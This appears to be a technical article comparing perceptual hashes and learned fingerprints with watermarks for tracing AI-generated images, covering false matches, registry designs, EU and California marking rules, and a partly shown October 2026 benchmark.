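# Perceptual Hashing as an Alternative to Watermarks for Tracing AI-Generated Images: False Matches and Evasion

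## How perceptual hashes and learned fingerprints recognise an image

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that a program computes from an image so that similar-looking images get similar strings. Online platforms and police forces have used these hashes for years to find copies of known illegal pictures. Microsoft offers an algorithm for this called PhotoDNA, and Facebook released another, PDQ, in 2019. A company that runs an image generator could trace its output the same way, by storing a hash of every picture the generator makes and searching the stored hashes whenever a copy turned up.

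The better-known way to trace AI-generated images is a watermark, a signal added to an image's pixels, or during its generation, that a detector can later read. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial, and that since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems that were on the market before August. The Act doesn't specify a technique. Whether stored hashes could replace watermarks depends on how well they survive editing, how often they match the wrong image and how easily someone can fool them, and all three follow from how a hash is built.

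### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the pixels. The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under this standard, a camera, editing program or image generator writes a manifest, a digitally signed set of statements about how the image was made and what happened to it afterwards. The manifest also includes a cryptographic hash of all or part of the file, called a hard binding. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, that is strong evidence that the manifest belongs to this file and that nobody has changed the protected content since. The manifest helps only while it stays attached to the image. Many platforms remove it on upload, and taking a screenshot does not copy it.

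A watermark is part of an image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. It may be one fixed mark shared by all images from a service, or a key that differs from image to image and points to a stored record. Someone has to embed it before the image is released, so a watermark detector cannot identify images that a service released before it began marking them.

Fingerprinting an image does not change it. The fingerprint can be a perceptual hash or a learned descriptor, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from the image for the same purpose. Anyone with the image and the algorithm can compute the fingerprint at any time, so a service could fingerprint its whole existing archive. A fingerprint alone does not show where an image came from. It is useful only with a registry, which stores the fingerprints of known images and the record linked to each one.

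C2PA classes both watermarks and fingerprints as soft bindings, which are identifiers that let software find an image's manifest after the two have been separated. The standard forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. A soft binding still matches after the file's bits have changed, so it cannot show that the file is unaltered. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints among the 53 algorithms on C2PA's soft-binding list in September 2026.

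Fingerprints and watermarks with individual keys both need a registry, but their identifiers come from different sources. A service can assign completely different watermark keys to two almost identical pictures, but their fingerprints will be almost identical because they are computed from the pictures themselves. This similarity causes much of the trouble with fingerprints.

### One generated image, from creation to lookup

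In one of C2PA's published use cases for recovering lost manifests, a designer illustrating a novel uses an AI tool to make an image of a well-known monument in a devastating flood. Somebody else takes a screenshot and posts it as news. In C2PA's version, viewers are led back to the manifest by a watermark. With a fingerprint instead, the recovery would work as follows.

When the tool finishes the image, the service computes its fingerprint and adds it to the registry with a pointer to a record, which may hold the manifest, the time, the model and the account that made the request. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, propose a version in which the generating company also encrypts and signs each hash, and the registry groups entries by company. The designer downloads the picture with its manifest inside.

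The screenshot is a new file with different bytes, probably a different resolution, and no manifest. The social network then shrinks and recompresses it, but a person can still easily see that it is the same picture.

A reader who doubts the news story runs a checking tool, which computes the fingerprint of the posted copy with the same algorithm that the service used. The two implementations must match closely. *gopdq* (2026), an open-source version of PDQ written in Go, carries a warning that its hashes may differ slightly from the original program's because the two use different software to resize images. The tool then searches the registry for entries near this fingerprint. C2PA has specified a web interface for such requests, which accepts either the fingerprint or the image itself. It returns a list of manifest identifiers, which may be empty and by default contains at most ten. A lookup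 can therefore return several candidates, and someone must decide beforehand how close two fingerprints have to be to count as a match.

If the registry has no close match, Singhi and colleagues pass the image to a classifier, a separate neural network that estimates from the pixels alone whether AI made it. They include this fallback because they think it is unreasonable to expect all generators and camera makers to register every image.

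### Why a cryptographic hash will not do

The simplest registry would store cryptographic hashes, which functions such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 compute from the raw bytes of a file. It would find only exact copies. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, attributes this to the "avalanche effect", in which changing one pixel produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. Cryptographers want that property because it stops anyone from learning about the input from the output. But it makes these hashes unsuitable for tracing images, because saving a PNG file as a JPEG changes the bytes, and therefore the hash, even though the picture looks the same.

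Minor changes to a file can be enough to get it past blocking by cryptographic hash, a problem police faced well before the makers of image generators did. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of Facebook's algorithms by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, cites the terrorist attack in Christchurch in March 2019, which showed how people could use such changes to redistribute terrorist material en masse.

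### From pixels to 256 bits

A perceptual hash is computed from the picture as it appears on the screen. The simplest kind is aHash (average hash). Ofcom describes a simplified version that converts the picture to greyscale, divides it into a 5 by 5 grid, averages the brightness within each square, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on which side of the overall average it falls. The resulting 25 bits are a very crude sketch of the picture. The real aHash uses an 8 by 8 grid, which gives 64 bits.

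PDQ is more elaborate. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that it draws heavily on an older algorithm called pHash, although the company built it from scratch. PDQ first shrinks a large picture to at most 512 pixels a side and replaces each pixel's colour with its brightness, a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. PDQ then blurs the picture and averages it down to a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 brightness values. Together, these steps remove small lettering, fine texture and most of the speckle caused by compression.

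The next step is a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of light and dark bands running across the picture, down it, or both ways at once, and the transform gives one number, a coefficient, for how strongly each pattern is present. If f(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 63, then up to a constant factor the coefficient for pattern (u, v) is

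F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

Here u is the number of half-waves across the width and v is the number down the height. A picture that is bright on the left and dark on the right has a large positive coefficient for u = 1, v = 0. High values of u and v correspond to fine detail.

PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of low-frequency coefficients and finds their median. Each coefficient above the median becomes a 1 and every other coefficient a 0, which gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The older pHash works the same way on a smaller scale. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) describes how it shrinks the picture to 32 by 32, keeps an 8 by 8 block of coefficients and produces 64 bits.

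Common edits change few of these bits. Compression and resizing mostly alter fine detail, which PDQ has already discarded. Changing the contrast multiplies all the coefficients and their median by about the same factor, so each coefficient stays on the same side of the median, unless the edit pushes parts of the picture to pure black or white. A bit flips only when an edit moves its coefficient across the median, which is most likely for coefficients already close to it.

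PDQ hashes are unreliable for nearly blank pictures, such as a plain gradient, because most coefficients are tiny and fall on one side of the median or the other almost by chance. PDQ therefore gives each hash a quality score from 0 to 100, and *gopdq* advises users to discard results below 50. A registry that followed this advice would have no usable PDQ entry for some of the flatter images a generator produces.

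### Distance and threshold

To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. That count is the Hamming distance. With eight bits in place of 256, and a rule that a distance of 2 or less is a match, it works like this:

| Image | Hash | Distance from the registered image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered image | 10110010 | 0 | – |
| Compressed copy | 10101010 | 2 | match |
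| Unrelated image | 01010110 | 4 | no match |

All three hashes contain four ones, as they would if each bit recorded whether a value was above the median. Two strings with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places, so PDQ distances for good-quality images are nearly always even. The unrelated image's hash differs in half of its bits, as two random hashes would on average.

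Two images count as a match when the distance between their hashes is below a chosen threshold. For PDQ the usual threshold is 30 bits out of 256. Dalins and colleagues report that the algorithm's developers recommended this figure but also mentioned 20, and left the final choice to whoever builds the system. Unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, checked this on some 50 million pairs of photographs from Flickr and found a mean distance of exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. A threshold of 30 is about twelve standard deviations below that mean, which is an enormous margin for a typical pair, but the closest pair in the sample differed in only about 10 bits. The collection may well have contained near-duplicates, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed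 only files that were identical byte for byte.

Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, gives PDQ distances between one sample picture and its altered copies: 2 bits after heavy JPEG compression, 10 after shrinking, 14 after noise on 40% of the pixels and 18 after a crop of ten pixels. A different picture was 120 bits away. All four copies would match at a threshold of 30. The noisy and cropped copies would still match at 20 but not at 12. One picture proves little about edits in general, but it shows that the threshold has to fall between the distances for altered copies and those for different pictures.

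Harsher edits can make the distances between originals and their altered copies overlap with the distances between unrelated images. McKeown makes the general point that any threshold then trades missed copies against false matches, which are matches between images that are not copies of each other. For Ofcom, the right threshold depends on the use. A platform can use a loose threshold if a human reviews every match, but a system that automatically identifies the user behind a picture needs a much tighter one.

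### Learned descriptors

A learned descriptor replaces the fixed procedure of a perceptual hash with a neural network. The network converts an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features. Nobody decides in advance what each number represents. Training adjusts the network until the lists have the properties its developers want. The base version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, produces 768 numbers per image.

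Such a list defines an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Two images are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine for (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, which corresponds to a right angle. Two images count as a match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, whereas with Hamming distance they match if the distance is below one.

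Stored as 32-bit numbers, 768 features take up 3,072 bytes per image, and a registry may hold many millions of images. A common way to save space is to keep only the sign of each number, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Singhi and colleagues do this in DinoHash, their hash built on DINOv2. They first apply principal component analysis, which recombines the 768 features into 96 that are uncorrelated across a large set of images. They then keep the signs, which take up 96 bits, or 12 bytes, and compare the results by Hamming distance, as with PDQ. Without this recombining, correlated features would produce bits that repeat one another, and unrelated images would agree more often than independent coin tosses would.

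Taking signs roughly preserves the angle between two arrows. If the directions that divide 1 from 0 are random, the expected share of differing bits equals the angle divided by 180 degrees, so arrows 18 degrees apart would differ in a tenth of their bits on average. But taking signs discards each feature's size. Features of 0.01 and 5 both become 1, though a slight edit can flip the first and few edits will flip the second.

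A descriptor responds to different features of an image depending on how its network was trained. Kazempourradi and colleagues distinguish networks trained to recognise copies from those trained for general use. SSCD is a copy detector. Its developers trained it by contrastive learning, showing the network heavily altered versions of the same picture and adjusting it to bring their descriptors closer together and move those of other pictures further away. An additional training term spreads the descriptors over the available space so that unrelated images do not cluster together. Another copy detector won the descriptor track of the Image Similarity Challenge 2021 (ISC21), a competition with a reference set of one million images. Its training used a large memory bank, a stock of descriptors from earlier images that serve as further examples of what not to match. To separate similar-looking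 but unrelated pictures, it also subtracts part of their descriptors from each image's descriptor.

DINOv2 and CLIP were built for other purposes, and developers use both for tasks such as sorting or searching pictures by subject. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images paired with their captions. Both give photographs of different lighthouses similar fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues see this as an advantage when someone has heavily cropped or warped a copy, because the subject is still recognisable after the layout has changed. However, it also creates a risk of matching two different photographs of the same object. A registry of generated images would face this risk if a thousand users asked for an astronaut on a horse, because the service would have to tell the results apart.

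### Layout and meaning

aHash, pHash and PDQ record the coarse arrangement of light and dark in an image. People often describe perceptual hashes as capturing an image's meaning, or "semantic content", which is misleading for these three. The forensic literature has encouraged this description by using "semantic" for any method that looks at the picture instead of the bytes. A Facebook chart that Cole reproduces labels these hashes "syntactic" and keeps "semantic" for machine learning. Ofcom gives the example that two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not.

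McKeown tested what the bits contain by pasting the same small image into the top left corner of 20,000 Flickr photographs and measuring which bits of the hash still helped to tell matching pairs from unrelated ones. Bits that depend on the shared corner stop helping. For aHash, these bits formed a solid block in the top left of the 8 by 8 grid, so the hash is close to a map of the picture. For pHash and PDQ, they formed a crisscross pattern of rows and columns, as expected when every wave pattern spans the whole image.

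Reversing a picture left to right changes the sign of every coefficient with an odd u and leaves the others unchanged. About half of PDQ's bits then flip, so the mirrored copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image would be, even though its meaning has not changed.

McKeown ran the same test on NeuralHash, Apple's 96-bit neural network hash, and found no spatial pattern, only something like noise. He concludes that learned hashes may not encode position the way classical ones do. The test covered only one learned hash, and the lack of a visible spatial pattern is not yet evidence that the bits represent meaning, though the result is consistent with how these networks learn. Only learned descriptors come close to capturing semantic content, and general networks such as CLIP do so more than copy detectors such as SSCD. Capturing more meaning does not always help tracing, because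 the aim is to find one particular picture and many others may have the same meaning.

### What a match is supposed to prove

A trace can show whether a generator made an image, which service ran the generator, and which generation record, and so which account, the image came from. The reader of the fake flood story needs to know only whether the image was generated. A regulator or a rival company may want to know which service was used, and the police or the victim of a faked nude will want to know which account.

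A classifier like the one Singhi and colleagues keep as a fallback can only estimate whether an image is AI-generated. A watermark shared by all images from one service, if detected, shows that the image is AI-generated and which service made it, but not which account. Only an individual watermark key or a fingerprint match can lead to a single record.

A false match does more harm as it identifies the source more specifically, from AI generation in general to a particular service to an individual account. If a registry falsely matches a real photograph to a generated image, viewers may dismiss a true picture as fake, though the photographer can produce the original file to dispute the match. If the match names the wrong service, a company has to answer for an image it did not make, and the company that did make it is not told. If it names the wrong account, a person may lose access to a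 service or come under investigation for an image they have never seen. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe the general danger as a false match attaching somebody else's provenance to a piece of content.

Errors also become more frequent as the question becomes more specific, because fewer answers count as right. Suppose two users of the same service make very similar pictures of a red car, and a lookup of the first picture returns the record of the second. The trace is right that the image is AI-generated and right about the service, but it identifies the wrong user. To use invented numbers, suppose one lookup in a hundred returns the wrong record, and nine in ten of those wrong records come from the correct service. The answer about the service is then wrong once in a thousand lookups, and the answer about the account is wrong up to once in a hundred. A fingerprint good enough to label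 images as AI-generated may therefore be far from good enough to identify users.

If a search finds no match, the image's origin remains unknown. It may be a photograph, an image from a service that keeps no registry, the output of a model run on a private computer, or a registered image edited enough that it no longer matches within the threshold.

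## Three views of whether hashes can replace watermarks

People who build tracing systems disagree about how much to trust a hash match. Some want hashes to replace watermarks entirely. Adobe uses fingerprints alongside watermarks and signed metadata, and the European Union's guidance for AI companies treats fingerprints as an optional addition to the other two. Researchers at Microsoft treat a hash match as a lead that a person should check before anyone relies on it.

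### Hashes instead of watermarks

Singhi and colleagues argue for replacing watermarks with hashes. Anyone who holds a copy of a watermarked image can try to remove the mark, but a hash is stored in a registry, so the image contains nothing to strip. They add that most neural-network watermarks hide their message in fine detail, which blurring, JPEG compression and screenshots destroy. Anyone who obtains a leaked or openly released watermarking model can also remove marks from images or add them to others.

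A hash stored in a registry cannot be stripped from an image, as supporters of watermarks accept. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) describes fingerprinting as a passive signal with nothing to strip or replace. But someone without access to the registry can still alter the image until its hash no longer matches, and the trace then fails just as it does when a watermark is removed. Hashing therefore resists evasion better than watermarking only if breaking the match takes more visible damage to the image than erasing a watermark does.

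The argument about fine detail does not apply to every watermark. Collomosse and Parsons, who both work at Adobe, describe TrustMark, an open-source watermark trained to favour coarser patterns to make it more robust.

Watermarks also reduce image quality somewhat, while hashes leave the image unchanged. The usual measure of this loss is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer the marked image is to the unmarked one. Collomosse and Parsons report about 45 decibels for TrustMark and about 34 for its rival RoSteALS, and say that artists and designers typically reject anything below 40. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, 45 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 1.4 per pixel, and 34 decibels to about 5. Image quality is therefore an argument against some watermarks, but only a weak one against the best.

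Singhi and colleagues also object that marking each customer's images differently is impractical with millions of customers. Their example is Stable Signature, a method from Meta that builds the watermark into the image generator by retraining part of it, so a company would have to keep a separate version of the model for each customer. The criticism is fair for Stable Signature, but TrustMark avoids the problem because a single network can write any identifier into any finished image.

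### DinoHash and its cost per image

DinoHash is the hash that Singhi and colleagues offer in place of a watermark. They built it on DINOv2 because that network's training had already taught it to produce similar features for cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of a picture. The aim of reducing the features to 96 uncorrelated signs is a hash whose bits behave like 96 separate coin tosses. If they do, the chance that two unrelated images agree in at least τ bits is

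P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(96, i) / 2⁹⁶, summed over i from τ to 96

where M is the number of matching bits and C(96, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 96. If the registry demands 80 matching bits, the chance is about one in 100 billion.

Singhi and colleagues calculated their false-match rates from this formula because the rates were too small to measure in their experiments. The formula holds only if the bits are independent, and removing correlations between features does not guarantee independence. It also gives the rate for unrelated images, whereas a registry of generated images will contain many pictures made from nearly the same prompt.

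In tests by its own developers, DinoHash survived a simulated screenshot better than Stable Signature did. The developers also trained DinoHash to resist deliberate attacks, and they propose keeping the registry encrypted even during searches.

They concede that watermarks have one advantage for identifying the person who made an image. A watermark needs only one stored key per person, while a hash registry needs one entry per image, which they expect to take more memory and slow down searches.

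The hashes themselves take little storage. If a service made ten million images a day, its DinoHashes, at 12 bytes each, would add up to about 44 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Searching them is harder than looking up a watermark key, which only requires an exact match. A hash search has to find every entry within a certain distance, and each added entry is another chance of a wrong match. A watermark system loses its storage advantage when a service wants each image to lead to its own manifest, because it then also needs one record per image.

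### A shared registry on a blockchain

If one company runs a hash registry, everyone else has to trust that company's records. *Provenance Verification of AI-Generated Images via a Perceptual Hash Registry* (Mohit, Aggarwal and Gondhalekar, 2026) proposes a registry that participating generators would share. Each generator would compute a 64-bit pHash of every image it makes and submit the hash to the registry. When someone uploads a picture to a social network, the network would compute the picture's pHash and search the registry.

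To keep the search fast, the registry sorts its hashes into 65,536 buckets by their first 16 bits. A search checks the bucket for the uploaded picture, the 16 buckets whose labels differ from that one by one bit, and the 120 that differ by two, 137 in all. With a million registered images spread evenly, each bucket holds about 15 hashes, so the search covers about 2,100 hashes instead of a million.

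The shortcut loses some matches. If an edit flips six of the 64 bits at random, there is about a 16% chance that three or more of them fall among the first 16. The search then skips the bucket that holds the original, and loosening the match threshold doesn't help.

Ordinary servers store the hashes, along with the time and the generator's name. The blockchain holds only a short cryptographic summary of each bucket, so anyone can check that the entries are unchanged. This protects the records but doesn't make matching more accurate. Two different pictures with the same pHash will match however securely the registry stores its hashes, yet Mohit and colleagues would flag any picture at distance zero as conclusively AI-generated. Their flowchart also labels every picture without a match "authentic", which contradicts their statement that the system recognises only images that a generator has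 registered.

The proposal for a shared hash registry makes several of the same complaints about watermarks as Singhi and colleagues do, including that edits can degrade or remove them. But it presents the registry as a complement to watermarks and AI detectors, while Singhi and colleagues, who propose DinoHash, argue for giving up watermarks.

### Hashes beside watermarks and metadata

Collomosse and Parsons reported in 2024 that Adobe fingerprinted many millions of images a day from Firefly, its image generator. The purpose is to recover Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA manifests, after a platform or user strips them.

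Adobe's fingerprint comes from a neural network trained, like SSCD, by contrastive learning to ignore resizing and recompression. The training also pushes apart the fingerprints of a picture and versions with what Collomosse and Parsons call editorial changes, so that an altered picture is not matched to the original's record. This suits a company that wants to attach the right credentials to each image, but it is less helpful for tracing fakes. Someone could generate a street scene and then paint in a burning car, and if the training has worked, the edited picture will no longer match the original. Singhi and colleagues, by contrast, want a hash to keep matching after someone has blanked out part of the picture and written over it.

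The search first compares fingerprints quickly to produce a shortlist, then uses a second neural network to examine the query alongside each candidate. Collomosse and Parsons found that they needed this second check to get a score that could exclude false matches at Adobe's scale. Their experience is evidence against the simplest kind of registry, in which any distance below a fixed threshold counts as a match.

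Even with that check, they do not think fingerprints are enough on their own. Most images on the web have no metadata. A browser that wanted to show Content Credentials would have to send a search to the registry for each of these images, perhaps dozens on a single page, and the registry's operator could learn what each reader was looking at. An empty result would not show whether the image had lost its manifest or never had one. A watermark solves this because the browser can detect it locally and search only when it finds one.

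Watermarks have their own weakness in this setting. For any browser to read the mark, the decoder has to be public, and people can then practise against it. They may learn to erase the mark or to copy it from one picture onto another. Adobe's answer to copying is to store each image's fingerprint in its signed manifest. A lookup then goes as follows:

1. The browser detects a watermark and reads an identifier from it.
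2. It uses the identifier to find the manifest.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the image on the page and compares it with the one in the manifest.
4. If they match, it displays the Content Credentials. If they don't, someone has probably moved the watermark from another image.

This means the fingerprint is only needed to confirm or reject a single candidate, not to find one image in a registry of billions, so the size of the registry does not add to the risk of a false match. The watermark identifies the candidate, and it can do so exactly. In the setting that Collomosse and Parsons describe, TrustMark hides 100 bits in an image and uses 28 of them to correct errors. The other 72 allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ different identifiers, far more than enough for every image to have its own.

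The combination helps only while the watermark is readable. If someone has removed both the metadata and the watermark, a service that combines methods can only search by fingerprint, which has all the problems of a registry that relies on hashes alone. It therefore still needs to know how reliable its fingerprint is.

Developers have registered far more watermarks than fingerprints on C2PA's list of soft bindings, but the list doesn't show how many images each algorithm covers. One fingerprint used by a large generator may cover more images than dozens of little-used watermarks.

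### The European marking duty

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the output of a generative system must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The provider's methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A hash registry can help with detection, but it does not seem to mark the image, because registering an image does not change it. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines treat marking and detection as separate requirements and require providers to meet both.

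The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does not let companies that sign it replace watermarks with hashes. Independent experts drafted the Code to give companies a recognised way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to mark their images in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They may add fingerprinting or logging (keeping a record of what the system has produced), but neither is sufficient alone under the Code.

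The role of fingerprinting shrank over successive drafts. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the December 2025 draft, providers should set up fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", given the nature of the service and the limits of metadata and watermarks. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a second draft that made fingerprinting optional but still named perceptual hashing as a suitable method for images. The final text of June 2026 keeps fingerprinting optional, no longer names perceptual hashing, and adds that fingerprinting alone is not enough.

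The Code lets a signatory use an alternative technique, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the required combination. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page, signing is voluntary and the Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. A company that relied on hashes alone could therefore stay outside the Code and argue its case with test results, or press for a change at the next review. It would still have to explain how hashing meets the requirement to mark images when it adds no mark to them.

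Interoperability is another difficulty, because someone who finds an unlabelled picture does not know which company's detector to try. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the ways signatories can solve this for watermarks by 2 February 2027. One is a publicly readable signpost in the image that directs software to the right detector. A hash-only system cannot do that because it puts nothing in the image. It would need a single shared registry, like the one Mohit and colleagues propose, or a service that forwards each query to every company's registry.

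The Code's privacy rules can also make tracing harder. Companies that choose fingerprinting or logging must let users control what is recorded and for how long, and must delete logs of output once these have served their purpose. But a fake may start to circulate years after someone made it, when its entry may already be gone from the registry. A user who planned to deceive people would also have a strong reason to opt out. A watermark stays in the image even if the company deletes its records, although one that holds only a key can't be used for tracing once the matching record is gone.

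California's approach is similar to the EU's. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the state's AI Transparency Act as requiring generators, from August 2026, to put a hidden disclosure in each image with details such as the provider's name and the date. A hash in a registry gives none of this information to someone who has the image file but no access to the registry.

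### A match as a lead to check

In a study for Microsoft, where they work, Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". They use "high-confidence validation" to mean the ability to verify with certainty, under defined conditions, claims about a file's origin and edits.

They reached that conclusion by working through 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get from an image's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Twenty gave high confidence, and in all of them the file matched the cryptographic hash in a signed manifest, which the tool had found either attached to the file or through the watermark. They gave their lowest confidence rating to the result where only the fingerprint matched.

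This is a demanding standard, and watermarks fail it too once the file has changed. If a social network recompresses an image, the cryptographic hash no longer matches, and Young and colleagues rate the result as low-confidence even if the watermark is still perfectly readable. Their standard is for checking whether a file is exactly what the signer released. Tracing a screenshot means finding which released picture it came from, and no method can do that with high confidence under their definition. Only a signed manifest like C2PA's can meet the standard they chose, and Microsoft co-founded C2PA. Their verdict is a good reason not to present a hash match as proof, but it does not show that watermarks trace altered copies better than hashes do.

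One of their ratings looks too strict even by their own standard. When a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file, they give the result the lowest rating and ask for human review, but when a watermark leads to the same match, they give it the highest. The cryptographic hash shows that the file is the signed one in both cases. This criticism doesn't apply to screenshots and recompressed copies, since their cryptographic hashes never match.

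Their practical objections to fingerprints are stronger. Two pictures that look different can have the same hash, and one search can return several candidates, so they recommend that a person check possible matches. That person needs a stored picture to compare, which a registry of hashes alone doesn't have. If the service that makes ten million images a day also kept a 20-kilobyte thumbnail of each, its yearly storage would grow from about 44 gigabytes to about 73 terabytes.

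Keeping the images also gives up much of the privacy of a registry that holds only hashes. As a compromise, Singhi and colleagues suggest storing an encrypted copy of each image, which the parties that run the registry would decrypt together only under agreed conditions, such as a very close match. Those parties would still have to pay to store the images.

Young and colleagues warn that a registry operator may also be unable to switch to a new hashing algorithm when the old one proves weak. A program can compute a new hash only from the image, not from the old hash, so a service that has deleted its images cannot upgrade their entries.

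A small edit, perhaps to one digit on a sign, can change what a picture means while leaving its fingerprint almost unchanged. The registry would still correctly identify where most of the picture came from, but a reader might take that as evidence that the altered sign is genuine. Adobe trains on editorial changes to try to prevent this. Whole-image fingerprints also usually fail to identify a generated face that someone has pasted into a different scene.

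Young and colleagues do see uses for fingerprints, such as finding copies of known illegal pictures, tracing leaks, comparing versions of a picture to see what has changed, and catching forged watermarks. They recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that companies make weaker signals, including possible fingerprint matches, available to forensic investigators. They worry that the public will trust a weak result too much, and that someone could exploit this trust to make a real photograph look synthetic.

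Adobe uses a second neural network to check for false matches, whereas Young and colleagues would leave that check to a person. If the network makes few enough mistakes, automatic lookup is reasonable for low-stakes uses such as displaying a label. Human review of every possible match would be slow and expensive for a service that handles millions of images a day, but it is much easier to justify before accusing a particular user.

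### Images that no registry holds

All of these systems rely on the company that generates an image to compute or embed something at the time and keep the records. People who run a model with openly released weights on their own computers don't need such a company, and they can keep their images out of a registry by skipping the registration step. Young and colleagues expect malicious images from open-source models to carry none of these disclosures.

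Watermarks have a small advantage for open models. Developers can train a model so that its weights produce the mark, and Cooley reports that the first draft of the EU Code suggested this for open models. The final version only encourages developers to build marking into their models. A hash registry has no equivalent, because a model's weights can't make a private computer send hashes to a server. A built-in watermark may catch careless users, but Singhi and colleagues point out that users who have the model can remove the mark, either by retraining the model or by combining several differently marked copies.

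The remaining option is a classifier, which Singhi and colleagues use when a search finds no match. They tested theirs on photographs and on images from four commercial generators, after cropping and compressing them. The best version averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 58% for DALL-E 2 to 98% for DALL-E 3. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. The European Commission's Code treats such detectors as too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

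Hashes are useful for images from private models only after a fake has come to light. Anyone can then compute its hash and add it to a list of known fakes, whatever model it came from. Platforms can use the list to find further copies, as they already do for illegal pictures. This helps limit the spread of a fake but does not identify who made it.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how long a company should keep records of what its users make, but much of it depends on measurements. Singhi and colleagues' case for replacing watermarks holds only if hashes survive ordinary cropping, compression and screenshots better than good modern watermarks do. If the two survive equally well, the remaining advantages of hashes are slightly better image quality and the ability to cover images that a service released without a watermark.

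Regeneration could strengthen the case for hashes. This technique adds noise to an image or encodes it, then rebuilds it with a generative model. It can erase a watermark and leave a picture that looks much the same. Since a hash depends on how the picture looks, it might still match, but only if the rebuilt picture stays close enough to the original.

The three camps disagree most about false matches. The coin-toss formula behind DinoHash implies that they hardly ever happen. Adobe needed a second network to exclude them, and Young and colleagues want people to check for them. Which camp is right depends on how often a search returns the wrong image in a registry of billions of pictures, many of them nearly identical.

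Attackers could undermine any of these positions. If a barely visible change can break a hash match, it matters little that the image contains no watermark to strip. If an attacker can also make an unrelated photograph match a registered image, even Adobe cannot reliably use the fingerprint to catch copied watermarks, and the case for having a person check each match becomes much stronger.

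## Which ordinary edits hashes and watermarks survive

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same edited copies, and each method traced roughly six copies in ten. DinoHash did much worse in that study than its developers' own test had suggested.

### The October 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 21 image fingerprints, including perceptual hashes such as aHash, pHash and PDQ, and learned descriptors such as DINOv2, SSCD and the winner of the ISC21 descriptor track. They left out PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash for licensing reasons, and Adobe's network because its code is not public.

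The researchers used product photographs from Amazon Berkeley Objects, a public collection of images from marketplace listings. They registered 5,000 as the images to trace and added 100,000 photographs of other products, which the search had to tell apart from them. Listings often reuse photographs, so the researchers removed 6,015 of the added pictures that looked like copies. The detection rates depend heavily on this clean-up, which left 98,985 entries in total.

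They then applied each of 35 edits to 2,000 of the registered images. The edits include JPEG and WebP compression, shrinking, crops that keep 30% to 90% of each side, rotations, a mirror flip, changes to brightness and colour, blur, noise, added text and emoji, and pasting the picture into a screenshot or onto another photograph. Two edits combine several steps, one imitating a social network and the other imitating someone rephotographing the picture. Including the unedited image, that makes 36 queries per image and 72,000 in all.

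To compare the fingerprints fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold by experiment so that all had the same risk of a false match. They applied the same 35 edits to 769 photographs that were not in the registry and compared every version with every registered image, about 2.7 billion pairs in total. The main results use a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million, which is the probability that one unregistered image falsely matches one registered image. At that rate, about 274 of the 2.7 billion pairs could pass. An edited copy counted as detected only if its true original was the closest entry in the registry and passed the threshold.

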